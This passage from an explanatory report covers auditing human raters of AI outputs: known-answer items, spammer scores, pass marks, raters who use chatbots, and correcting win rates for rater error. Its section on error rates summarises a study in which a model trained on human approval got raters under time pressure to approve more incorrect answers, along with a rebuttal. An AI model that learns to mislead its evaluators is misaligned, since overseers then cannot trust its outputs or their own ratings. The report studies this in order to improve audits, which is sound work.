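The joint method's advantage disappears if its statistical model is wrong. In one simulation, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler gave the raters biases but analysed their answers with a model that assumed none. The joint method then needed almost half of each rater's items to have known answers, and it still did worse than scoring raters on the known-answer items alone. An auditor can guard against this by calculating both scores, because a large difference between them suggests that the model doesn't fit.

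The square-root rule had mixed results on real data. It worked well for 386 people predicting the margins of American football games. For 155 students estimating the prices of household goods, the best number of known-answer items was higher than the rule predicted, though using the predicted number reduced accuracy only slightly. All of the students tended to guess too low, and comparing them with one another could not have revealed that.

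These results apply only to continuous quantities, and raters of AI systems mostly choose between options. In a published reply to the NeurIPS conference's reviewers, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler said that they expected the same general pattern for choices and had found a square-root rule for one standard model, with a constant that depends on the details. The rule is also meant to get the best answers to the target items, and it is a poor guide to judging an individual rater. A rater who gets nine out of ten known-answer items right has a Wilson interval for accuracy of 60% to 98%, which is too wide to justify a dismissal or a bonus. The auditor can narrow the interval by collecting the rater's answers to known-answer items over several weeks, but only if the rater's error rate stays the same during that time.

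### Whether a rater has a single error rate

People make more mistakes on harder items, and the basic Dawid-Skene method has no measure of difficulty. Item-response models add one. In a model called GLAD, which Jin and colleagues describe, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a/D))

where a is the rater's ability and D, which is always positive, is the item's difficulty. For a choice between two answers and a rater with positive ability, the probability approaches 100% on very easy items and falls towards 50%, the level of guessing, on very hard ones. The following table compares a weaker and a stronger rater:

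| Items | Difficulty (D) | Weaker rater (a = 1) | Stronger rater (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.25 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Medium | 1 | 73% | 95% |
| Hard | 4 | 56% | 68% |

If the real work is half medium and half hard, the weaker rater will be right about 65% of the time and the stronger one about 82%. In an audit that uses only easy items, they will score 98% and nearly 100%, which makes both look far better than they are and almost eliminates the gap between them. Selecting items by a reward model's certainty risks producing an easy set like this. Very hard items don't separate the two raters much better, because both are often guessing.

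The auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for each difficulty level, which a generator makes easy. Estimating the difficulty of the target items is harder, because nobody knows their answers. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, GLAD treats errors as symmetric, so it cannot represent a rater who misses many flaws but seldom raises a false alarm.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found little sign that fatigue changes accuracy over time. Among people who did small online tasks over long periods, accuracy fell by an average of 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy was steady within one type of task but differed between types, which is a reason not to carry a rater's score over from one project to another. However, these people could take a break or quit whenever they were tired, and someone rating long replies on a fixed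 shift may not be able to.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that sustained strain, including exposure to distressing content, affects which replies raters prefer, and it presents a plan for testing this but no finding yet. An auditor can look for changes in accuracy during a shift by spreading known-answer items across it and comparing results from different times. An overall average can hide such changes, since a rater who is right 95% of the time in the morning and 75% in the evening may still average 85%. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) model accuracy as varying over time and periodically update their estimates with fresh known answers.

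Error rates can also depend on who or what wrote the replies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that people working under time limits approved more incorrect answers from a model after it had been trained on human approval than before.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes how far that finding applies to ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that, in the reading-comprehension experiment, the reward model was never given the story the questions were about. The language model received such a short extract that in 86–88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer, so it could learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When they gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and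 had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original setup had produced no improvement. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators often lack the full context too.

The follow-up reran only one of the experiments and did not repeat the part with human raters. It gives good reason to doubt that normal training makes models this misleading. But it does not overturn the narrower observation that the same kind of rater made more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, which is what matters to an auditor. Chandna and colleagues themselves consider the underlying risk plausible.

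An error rate measured on one model's replies may therefore be out of date once the developer trains the next version. It may also differ from the rate on a generator's replies, because nobody has optimised the generator's planted errors to win a rater's approval. To check, the auditor can have the current model answer generated tasks, use the answer key to find its wrong answers, and count how many of those the raters approve.

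## Detecting raters who do not try

A low score can come from a rater who reads each task and gets it wrong, or from one who never reads it. Better instructions may help a rater who misunderstood the task, but not one who didn't read it. An auditor who wants to remove raters for not trying therefore needs a way to tell the two apart.

A spammer is a rater whose answers do not depend on the content of the item. Some spammers click at random, and others always give the same answer. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn this idea into a condition that an auditor can check. A rater is a spammer if the probability of each answer stays the same whatever the true answer is. In a choice between two replies, such a rater picks the first reply just as often when it is worse as when it is better. Sensitivity then equals one minus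 specificity, which makes Youden's J zero. Raykar and Yu's spammer score is the square of J:

S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Despite its name, a score near 0 indicates a spammer, and a perfect rater scores 1. Here are four invented raters who compare pairs of replies, with "the first reply is better" as the positive answer:

| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
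| Good rater | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the first reply | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |

The rater who reverses every answer gets the highest score, because an auditor who swaps those answers back will be right 90% of the time. Raykar and Yu's *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* simulated ten good raters, ten spammers and ten reversers. All the spammers ranked at the bottom, with the other two groups mixed together above them. This ranking suits someone who wants to recover the correct labels, but anyone deciding on bonuses should also check the sign of J to avoid rewarding reversers.

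Swapping also works only if the saboteur is consistent. The person who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst output to sabotage the models' training chose at random at other times. If someone who can find the better reply 90% of the time answers half the items honestly and reverses their answers on the other half, both rates are 0.5 and J is 0, so swapping the answers doesn't help.

The score extends to more than two answers, for example when raters may also call a tie. The auditor writes each row of the confusion matrix as proportions, compares every pair of rows, adds up the squared differences, and divides by C(C − 1), where C is the number of possible answers. A spammer's rows are all the same, so the score is 0. A rater who is right 80% of the time on three-way choices and splits the errors evenly scores 0.49.

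### What a score of zero leaves open

A J of 0 shows that a rater's answers are useless for finding the truth on the tested items, but it does not show why. Raykar and Yu count people who do not understand the criteria as spammers, along with bots. A rater who always chooses the longer reply has looked at both replies, but will also get a J of 0 if length is unrelated to correctness in the test.

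Unskilled raters can look like spammers when the items are hard. The weaker rater in the earlier example was right on 56% of hard items and 98% of easy ones. If that rater is wrong equally often on both kinds of true answer, J is 0.12 on the hard items and 0.96 on the easy ones. A rater who flips a coin has a J of 0 on both, so the easy items distinguish the unskilled rater from the spammer.

A biased rater leans towards one answer but still responds to the content. For example, a rater who flags most replies as flawed might have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.4, which gives a J of 0.35. The Dawid-Skene method can correct for this bias. A dissenting rater, who prefers caution where most people prefer frankness, looks unreliable only when compared with other raters, because this preference is not an error that an answer key could record.

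Small samples make all of these distinctions harder to draw. Because the score is a square, chance can only raise a coin-flipper's estimate above 0. The estimate averages 0.025 with 20 items of each kind and 0.1 with five. Many people who do paid tasks online label only a few items, so Raykar and Yu allow for this uncertainty by ranking raters on the lower end of a 95% interval for the score.

### Reported spam in AI rating work

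The best-known account of large-scale spam in commercial AI work concerns Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an Inc. magazine investigation into a Scale AI programme that helped train Google's models between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was supposed to use experts, but according to internal documents, people flooded it with gibberish, false information and chatbot text. A former manager recalled that the company's allocation team once put 800 spammers in one group, and they spammed every task. Many spammers still collected their pay, and some whom the company caught came back using a VPN to hide their location.

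A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards for removing spam before anything reached customers. The story gives no spam rate, so it cannot show how common the problem was. It also uses "spam" more broadly than the definition above, since it includes chatbot answers, which do depend on the content of the item.

Some of the memos and guidelines that Inc. obtained called for turning away or removing people from countries including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. A country ban excludes careful raters who live there while still admitting careless ones from elsewhere. With known-answer items, auditors can at least judge each rater on their own work.

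### What a pass mark costs

Auditors usually act on known-answer items by setting a pass mark. Suppose an auditor gives each rater ten comparisons and requires seven correct answers. Someone flipping a coin will pass about 17% of the time, while an honest rater whose true accuracy is 80% will fail about 12% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation for longer tests. The last two columns apply it to an invented pool of 1,000 raters, of whom 100 flip coins and 900 are honest and right 80% of the time.

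| Items | Needed to pass | Coin-flippers who pass | Honest raters who fail | Coin-flippers removed | Honest raters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% | 83 | 109 |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% | 94 | 78 |
| 40 | 28 | 0.8% | 4% | 99 | 39 |

With ten items, the auditor removes more honest people than spammers, because there are far more honest people. Forty items help a great deal, but more than a quarter of those who fail are still honest. Lowering the pass mark on the 40-item test from 28 to 26 would let through four coin-flippers instead of one and cut the number of honest raters removed from 39 to 7. Whether the lower mark is better depends on how much damage a spammer does and how much a dismissal harms the person dismissed.

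Companies may also apply the mark more than once. Appen, which runs a platform for such tasks, removes anyone whose accuracy falls below the minimum at any time and disregards all their answers, according to its help page *Guide To* test question settings. If a platform checked raters after the tenth item and after every further item up to the fortieth, about a third of the honest raters in the example would drop below 70% at some point, compared with the 4% who would fail a single check at the end. The platform would also discard their labels, most of which were correct.

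Using easier items allows a shorter test than lowering the pass mark does. If honest raters are right 95% of the time, the auditor can use 20 items and require 16 correct answers. Only 0.6% of coin-flippers will pass, and only about 0.3% of honest raters will fail. This test is half as long as the 40-item one and makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. The auditor still needs a separate set of harder items to measure skill, and the easy test is less effective against raters who try only some of the time. Someone who works properly on half the items and clicks at random on the rest will get 72.5% right on average and pass about one time in three.

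The mix of correct answers also matters because a rater who always picks the first reply can pass if that reply is usually the better one. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* advises roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. If the first reply is better in exactly half the tasks, a rater who always picks it scores 50% every time and can't pass by luck the way a random guesser sometimes does.

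Appen recommends accepting more than one answer where a question is partly subjective, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a post. This keeps honest raters from being marked wrong when the correct answer is debatable, but it also makes guessing easier. On a five-point scale, accepting two answers doubles the chance that a random click is marked correct, from 20% to 40%, so the pass mark has to allow for that.

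### Filters that need no answer key

Known-answer items take time, so many projects use the ordinary labels to look for spammers instead. The simplest filters remove people who seldom agree with others. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that such a filter has no natural stopping point. Removing the rater who disagrees most always raises average agreement, so an auditor could continue until only one rater was left.

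MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a statistical model of how raters produce labels. For each item, a rater tries with probability θ and otherwise spams. A rater who tries gives the correct answer, while one who spams draws an answer from a personal set of probabilities that do not depend on the item, such as "always the first option" or "half and half". An algorithm then finds the values of θ, the spamming habits and the true answers that best explain all the labels together.

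In a two-way choice, θ equals J. Suppose a rater tries 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first reply. When the first reply is better, this rater always picks it, so sensitivity is 1. When the second is better, the rater picks it 60% of the time, so specificity is 0.6 and J is 0.6, the same as θ. But θ cannot fall below 0, so MACE cannot describe a rater who reverses answers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to −1, in a model that learns the rewards and the raters' reliability together.

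Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The better version's estimates of raters' trustworthiness correlated with their true accuracy at 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement. The correlations for average kappa were similar to those for raw agreement on two of the sets but only 0.13 on the third, where nearly everyone correctly chose the same few labels.

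These tasks had right answers, so a rater who kept disagreeing with the majority was usually wrong. On matters of opinion, that inference fails. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested what happens there. They needed data in which somebody had already identified the spammers and kept their answers. Of 22 datasets they considered, only two qualified:

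- DICES-350, in which 123 raters judged the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Its creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers.
- A survey of 207 people who do paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 16 questions about their experience of the work and a seven-point scale. The researchers who ran it had marked 40 as spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues scored every rater with MACE, with average kappa, and with CrowdTruth, an agreement-based method that penalises disagreement less on ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-scoring raters a few at a time and compared the results with those from removing raters at random.

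The filters did poorly. In DICES-350, 85% of the raters are honest, so a filter that removes nobody classifies 85% of them correctly. MACE and kappa were more accurate than this when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and most accurate when they removed 2–4%. On the survey, no method was more accurate than removing nobody.

Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other raters. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave answers that varied too little. To see why the filters miss spammers, the researchers added artificial ones to the data. All three methods were good at finding spammers who answered at random but much worse at finding those who always gave the most common answer, because on questions where opinions differ, that answer agrees with other people's fairly often. MACE found every spammer of the second kind in DICES-350 but did badly on the survey, where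 most questions had the same most common answer, so a fixed response looked competent.

Filtering also changed the opinions in the data. On the survey, removing up to about 5% of raters left the average answers close to those of the non-spammers, and removing more moved them further away. CrowdTruth distorted the averages in DICES-350 after removing a much smaller share of raters. The methods generally reduced the variety of answers, since many of the people they removed were honest raters with minority views. A 5% limit would protect those people but would leave most of the spam. In DICES-350 it allows only six removals, so at least 13 of the 19 spammers would stay.

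The datasets' creators identified spammers using a mixture of manual checks, attention checks and information such as timing, and Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some of these labels may be wrong. Some of the "spammers" who looked just like honest raters may have been honest raters who failed an attention check. If so, the filters are better at finding spam than they appear, but they still cause distortion by removing people whom nobody suspected.

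Checking whether raters agree with themselves avoids comparing them with a majority, but it can change the data even more. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that some of these raters had no real preference to report. But without known correct answers, the shift does not show that the remaining verdicts were better. The check also misses spammers who give everything the same rating, because their ratings are perfectly consistent.

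### Whom generated items may wrongly exclude

Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding test questions with verifiable answers, though they did not try this themselves. Generated items have a clear advantage here because their answer key does not come from other raters. People who disagree about caution and frankness can still agree that Ana cannot speak before reaching the venue. Scoring against this key does not penalize raters for unusual values or reward them for matching the majority by always giving the same answer.

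Values can still enter the audit indirectly if people who fail the puzzles tend to hold different views from those who pass. A generated item tests reading, arithmetic and patience as well as effort. Raters working in a second language may need longer to read the conditions, and someone with good judgment about poetry or grief may do badly on timetable puzzles.

In another invented pool of 1,000 raters, everybody tries. English is a second language for 200 of them, who get 70% of the items right under time pressure, while the other 800 get 80%. A test that requires 28 correct answers out of 40 will remove about 42% of the second-language raters and 4% of the others, so the second-language share of the pool falls from 20% to 13%. If second-language raters also judge rudeness or bad advice differently, the reward model will learn less from their views, even though nobody was removed for holding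 them.

Working conditions can also lower a rater's score. In a survey of 160 American data workers published by the Communications Workers of America, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half felt the estimate was often too short for accurate work. A union helped run the survey and the figures are self-reported, but they make it risky to assume that a rater with a low score did not try.

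An auditor can reduce the harm by keeping the spam test easy, writing it in plain language, and comparing pass rates between groups. The auditor could also give raters who fail a second set of easy items with no time limit. Raters who were slow or misread the instructions would have a good chance of passing this time. More than 99% of raters who answer by coin flip would fail the 20-item version again.

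## Raters who recognise the test items or answer them with AI

A score on known-answer items reflects a rater's ordinary work only if the rater treats those items like any others. Oleson and colleagues report that at CrowdFlower, the company behind programmatic gold, accuracy on the real items fell from 97% to 85% over successive jobs as some raters learned a fixed set of test items. A rater who has memorised the answers can pass the test and rush through everything else, so the score stays high while the work gets worse. Raters can also collude to beat known-answer items, according to earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues, who warn that an audit with too few items is open to attack.

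With generated items, the auditor can give every rater new tests, so raters can't memorise the answers or pass them on. But new names and times don't hide the format, and a rater who has seen a few scheduling puzzles will still recognise them as tests and know when to concentrate.

A rater who tries only on the test items they recognise can pass without recognising all of them. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time when trying and 50% when clicking at random. The rater recognises 60% of the test items, tries on those, and clicks at random on everything else, including the target items, where only half of their answers are right. Their expected test score is still 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%, and they will reach a pass mark of 28 out of 40 nearly four times in five.

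Before using the items, an auditor can test how recognisable they are, for example by telling a few experienced raters that a batch contains tests and paying them for each one they find. If these raters do no better than guessing, the items are hard to recognise. The auditor can also add real scheduling requests from users to the workload, so that raters can't identify a test by its format. During the audit, a rater who spends three minutes on every scheduling puzzle and twenty seconds on everything else may have spotted the tests, although puzzles also take longer to answer honestly.

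### When pay depends on passing

Even if raters cannot recognise the test items, a reward for passing can change how hard they work. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, study this with a principal-agent model. Economists use such models when one party (the principal, here the company) pays another (the agent, here the rater) for work it cannot fully observe.

The company first offers a base payment, plus a bonus for passing a test of n known-answer items. The rater then chooses how much effort to put in, which the company never sees. Each further step up in effort is at least as burdensome to the rater as the one before. The rater picks the level that best balances expected pay against effort, while the company wants good labels at a low price. Liu and colleagues compare the result with an ideal case in which the company can see the rater's effort and pay for exactly the level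 it wants.

The company falls short of this ideal because a rater who works as hard as the company wants can still fail the test through bad luck. In the model, raters dislike risk, so a job with an uncertain bonus has to pay more on average to attract them. The less predictable the test result, the more this costs the company.

If a rater's effort were fixed at a level above the pass mark, a longer test would solve the problem quickly. The unpredictability of the result would shrink exponentially, so every extra batch of items would divide it by about the same factor. Liu and colleagues prove that when raters choose their effort, the best rate a pass-or-fail bonus can guarantee is proportional to

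1 / √(n log n)

By this formula, going from 100 items to 400 divides the unpredictability by only about 2.3, and the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks at the same rate.

This is because a longer test lets the rater put in less effort and aim closer to the pass mark. Suppose a rater needs 70% to earn a $20 bonus, and each percentage point of accuracy above guessing takes effort worth 40 cents. The rater adds effort until one more point would raise the expected bonus by less than 40 cents.

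| Known-answer items | Needed to pass | Accuracy the rater chooses | Chance of failing | Chance of failing if accuracy stayed at 79% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 79% | 6% | 6% |
| 160 | 112 | 76% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 640 | 448 | 74% | 1.3% | Less than one in a million |

With 40 items, luck affects the score a lot, so the rater keeps a margin of nine points above the pass mark. With 640 items, the score is much closer to true accuracy, so a margin of four points is enough. The longer test measures this rater more precisely, but it also leads the rater to do worse work. The company could raise the pass mark to about 75% to bring the rater's accuracy back to 79%, but the rater would still fail a little over 1% of the time.

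A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that a different payment scheme helps. If pay rises in proportion to the score, the company's shortfall shrinks as 1/n, the fastest rate any scheme can achieve in the paper's model. However, the company has less control over how much effort the rater settles on. The slow rate applies to raters who can finely adjust how careful they are. The paper also notes that the exponential rate returns when raters can choose between only a few levels of effort. A spammer who either reads the items or doesn't is close to this case, so ordinary statistics remain a good guide to catching spammers.

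Real raters may be less able to do this than the model assumes, because they would have to know the pass mark and judge how their effort affects their score. Liu and colleagues gave each of their 90 raters only two known-answer items, so their experiment could not test how behaviour changes as tests get longer. The model also assumes that raters put the same effort into test items and target items, which may not be true if they can tell the two apart.

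### What a pass means when AI can take the test

A rater can do well on the test with almost no effort by using a chatbot, because tasks with mechanical answers, such as scheduling five talks under four conditions, are among those current AI systems do best. The auditor then records the chatbot's error rate as the rater's. A larger bonus for passing gives the rater more reason to use a chatbot.

How well the score reflects the quality of the labels then depends on how the rater handles the target items. Someone who uses AI for the puzzles and clicks through the rest will have an excellent score and useless labels. If AI answers the target items too, the labels may be quite good, but the company has paid for human feedback and received AI feedback. Many developers use AI feedback on purpose, and they can generate it more cheaply themselves. They hire people for judgments where human preferences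 are the standard, and a company that doesn't know which labels came from AI can't tell whose preferences its reward model has learned.

AI can also influence the labels of raters who don't hand over the whole task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 raters made more than 7,000 judgments on subjective labelling tasks, some of them after seeing an AI model's suggestion. The suggestions made raters more confident but no faster. Raters adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels moved towards the AI's. Grading AI models against these labels raised the models' scores, for some labels by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

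Raters who use AI can look like good raters on the usual agreement checks. In *TaP* (2025), people and AI models judged the same 300 pairs of replies. The human raters agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and the AI models more than 90% of the time. If half of a company's raters secretly switched to AI, agreement would probably rise, and the Dawid-Skene method could give the switchers the lowest estimated error rates. Liu and colleagues' companion paper proposes showing raters some comparisons twice and checking that they give the same answer both times. This is a sensible test for random clicking, but a rater using a chatbot that repeats its answers will pass.

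Software that looks for AI-written text is no help either when a rater's only output is a choice between two replies. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method for this situation that measures what a rater's answers add to an AI's:

1. The auditor has an AI model answer the same questions and groups them by its answer. One group might contain all the comparisons in which the AI chose the first reply.
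2. Within a group, the auditor measures how often the rater and a colleague give the same answer to the same comparison.
3. The auditor subtracts how often the rater's answer to one comparison matches the colleague's answer to a different one.

Suppose two honest raters each choose the first reply in 70% of this group. Their answers to different comparisons will match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If their answers to the same comparison match 76% of the time, the score is 0.18 (0.76 − 0.58), which means both are responding to something the AI's answer didn't capture. A rater who copies the AI always picks the first reply here, so their answers match an honest rater's 70% of the time whether the comparisons are the same or different, and the score is 0.

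The method has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Tests on two subjective labelling datasets and five AI models supported it for simple cheating, where a rater copies the AI or guesses on some questions, even when the auditor and the cheater used the same AI model. A rater who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the AI's answer is much harder to catch, and the researchers say that doing so may require substantial checking against known answers. Raters also score higher for any habit that they share with other human raters but not with the AI, including a bad one.

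The method also cannot show who answered a generated item. On an easy scheduling puzzle, a careful person and a capable AI both give the correct answer. The person's answers therefore add nothing to the AI's, so the careful person also scores 0. These items are useful because everyone can agree on the correct answer, but that also makes it impossible to tell from a correct answer who produced it.

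### How common AI use is

Cox's reporting shows that some people who rate outputs for OpenAI have used AI to do the work, but the available figures on how common such AI use is come from online surveys and general crowdsourcing. Researchers in that field also disagree about what to count. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get AI help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a recruitment platform with no human involvement. AI help with answers is the most obvious risk in rating work, and it also has the strongest evidence of widespread use.

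Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 said they had seen AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. These figures count researchers who had noticed at least one case, so they don't show what share of answers came from AI. Many of the signs were also subjective, such as a writing style that seemed typical of AI, and only nine of the 44 had had workers tell them about it. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.)

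Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated the share of people who answer surveys with AI. In the summer of 2025, they ran a five-minute survey about drones on two platforms, recorded copying and pasting, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. They suspected four out of 50 people (8%) of using AI on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 41 out of 49 (84%) on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%, so a good record on a platform offers little protection. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and about 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. They suspected nobody in a separate Prolific group that they had asked not to use AI, but with 50 people in each group, the difference between four and none could be chance.

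Xu and Malkin's survey included a simple reading-comprehension question, which the leading chatbots all answered correctly when the researchers tried it. Only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. If raters behave the same way, easy items with known answers will still catch some of those who use AI, but not those who use it for everything.

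Speed was a poor clue to AI use. The suspected users took a median of ten minutes and everyone else took six, although the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 28 of the 44 researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use, as do the reviewers on the OpenAI project that Cox described.

Studies of AI agents, which can complete a whole survey on their own, disagree more sharply. A 2026 review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, concludes that agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks, but this doesn't show how often people use them. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* estimated that with 5,200 respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study found that fewer than 1% of about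 4,800 responses from twelve companies were likely to be machine-written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Mechanical Turk. The study's later abstract describes the 5,200 respondents as 13 samples from 10 platforms and gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

Even the Mechanical Turk cases looked more like scripted bots than AI. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots the researchers ran through the survey outscored people on nearly every measure. The study concludes that differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents are a much bigger problem than AI agents.

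Prolific, which sells access to survey respondents, funded the study and built its detection tool. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, and one other author work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. The remaining authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that the company did not pay them. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five systems, one of which was Prolific's own, so the trial can't show how well the tool detects others. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who showed in 2025 that AI agents could get through online surveys, objects that nobody outside Prolific can verify the results because the company has not made the tool available.

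Another 2026 study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI detection tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Among people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed. False alarms at that rate can't explain the 41% figure, unless people answering online at home fail for reasons that don't arise in person, such as distraction. Both studies found large differences between platforms, including some platforms with little sign of agents.

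Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger. Completing one survey, they say, does not show that an agent can build up a credible account history and avoid a platform's checks on devices and behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code for the 2025 study. Gordon and a former adviser to Prolific co-wrote the letter, which the group published themselves after the journal PNAS rejected it. Gordon makes a similar case in Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*. Much of the reassuring evidence therefore comes from people connected with Prolific, which profits from trust in online respondents. Their distinction between what agents can do and what happens in practice is still fair.

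It is unclear which of these figures best fits the raters of AI systems. A lawyer on a managed project has more to lose from being dismissed than someone filling in a five-minute survey for $1.25, but also has more reason to ask a chatbot during a long shift of difficult comparisons. To check whether scores reflect the raters' own skill, an auditor could retest a random sample of raters under supervision, using new items from the same generator. If scores drop sharply, some raters probably used AI the first time, although nerves and an unfamiliar setting can also lower scores.

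## Correcting win rates and reward-model training for measured errors

The raters who remain after an auditor removes the spammers still make mistakes, which affect every percentage and reward model that a company derives from their labels. An auditor who knows the error rates can sometimes correct for them without collecting the labels again, and the simplest case is correcting a single percentage.

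Suppose a company compares two AI systems, and raters prefer system A's reply in 60% of the comparisons. The auditor gives both systems generated tasks, keeps the pairs in which exactly one system answered correctly, and mixes these pairs into the raters' work. When A's reply is correct, the raters choose it 85% of the time, which is their sensitivity. When B's reply is correct, they choose it 75% of the time, which is their specificity. They lean towards A, perhaps because it writes longer replies. (These numbers, and the others in this section, are invented unless a source is named.)

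Let π be the share of comparisons in which A's reply really is better. Raters choose A either correctly, when A is better, or by mistake, when B is better:

observed rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for π gives

π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, the correction gives (0.60 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.60, or about 58%.

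The correction can also raise a win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI judges and derive the point at which the bias changes direction:

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For these raters, the raw and true win rates are equal at 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%. The raw figure is too high when A's true win rate is below that and too low when it is above. For example, a system that was really better in 80% of comparisons would appear to win only 73%.

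These corrections assume that one reply in each comparison is truly better, which is reasonable for two timetables but doubtful for two poems. Lee and colleagues treat human verdicts as the truth and assume that some fixed rule has settled any disagreements. An auditor could likewise define the better poem as the one that careful raters would choose given plenty of time. But the error rates from generated tasks measure mistakes against a different standard, so they may not apply to this one.

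### Why the correction is unstable when J is small

The formula divides by J, so it magnifies any error in the numbers that go into it. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which for a win rate is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + π² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

Here p is the observed rate from n comparisons, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ items, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ items. Suppose the company has 1,000 comparisons and the auditor has 100 answers to each kind of known-answer item. The raw win rate of 60% has a 95% interval of 57% to 63%, which looks like a clear win. The corrected rate of 58% has an interval of 48% to 69%, which includes a tie. A million more comparisons would barely narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the known-answer items. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the margin of error would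 fall from ten points to about six.

The next table shows how quickly the margin grows. System A's true win rate is always 60%, the raters are equally accurate on both kinds of item, and the numbers of comparisons and known-answer items are the same as before.

| Raters' accuracy | J | Observed win rate | Effect of a one-point error in the observed rate | 95% margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
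| 95% | 0.9 | 59% | 1.1 points | ±5 points |
| 80% | 0.6 | 56% | 1.7 points | ±11 points |
| 65% | 0.3 | 53% | 3.3 points | ±25 points |

The correction can therefore remove a bias and still leave the company with a worse estimate, one with a larger average squared error than the raw figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Matthias Greiner showed this for disease surveys in 2003.

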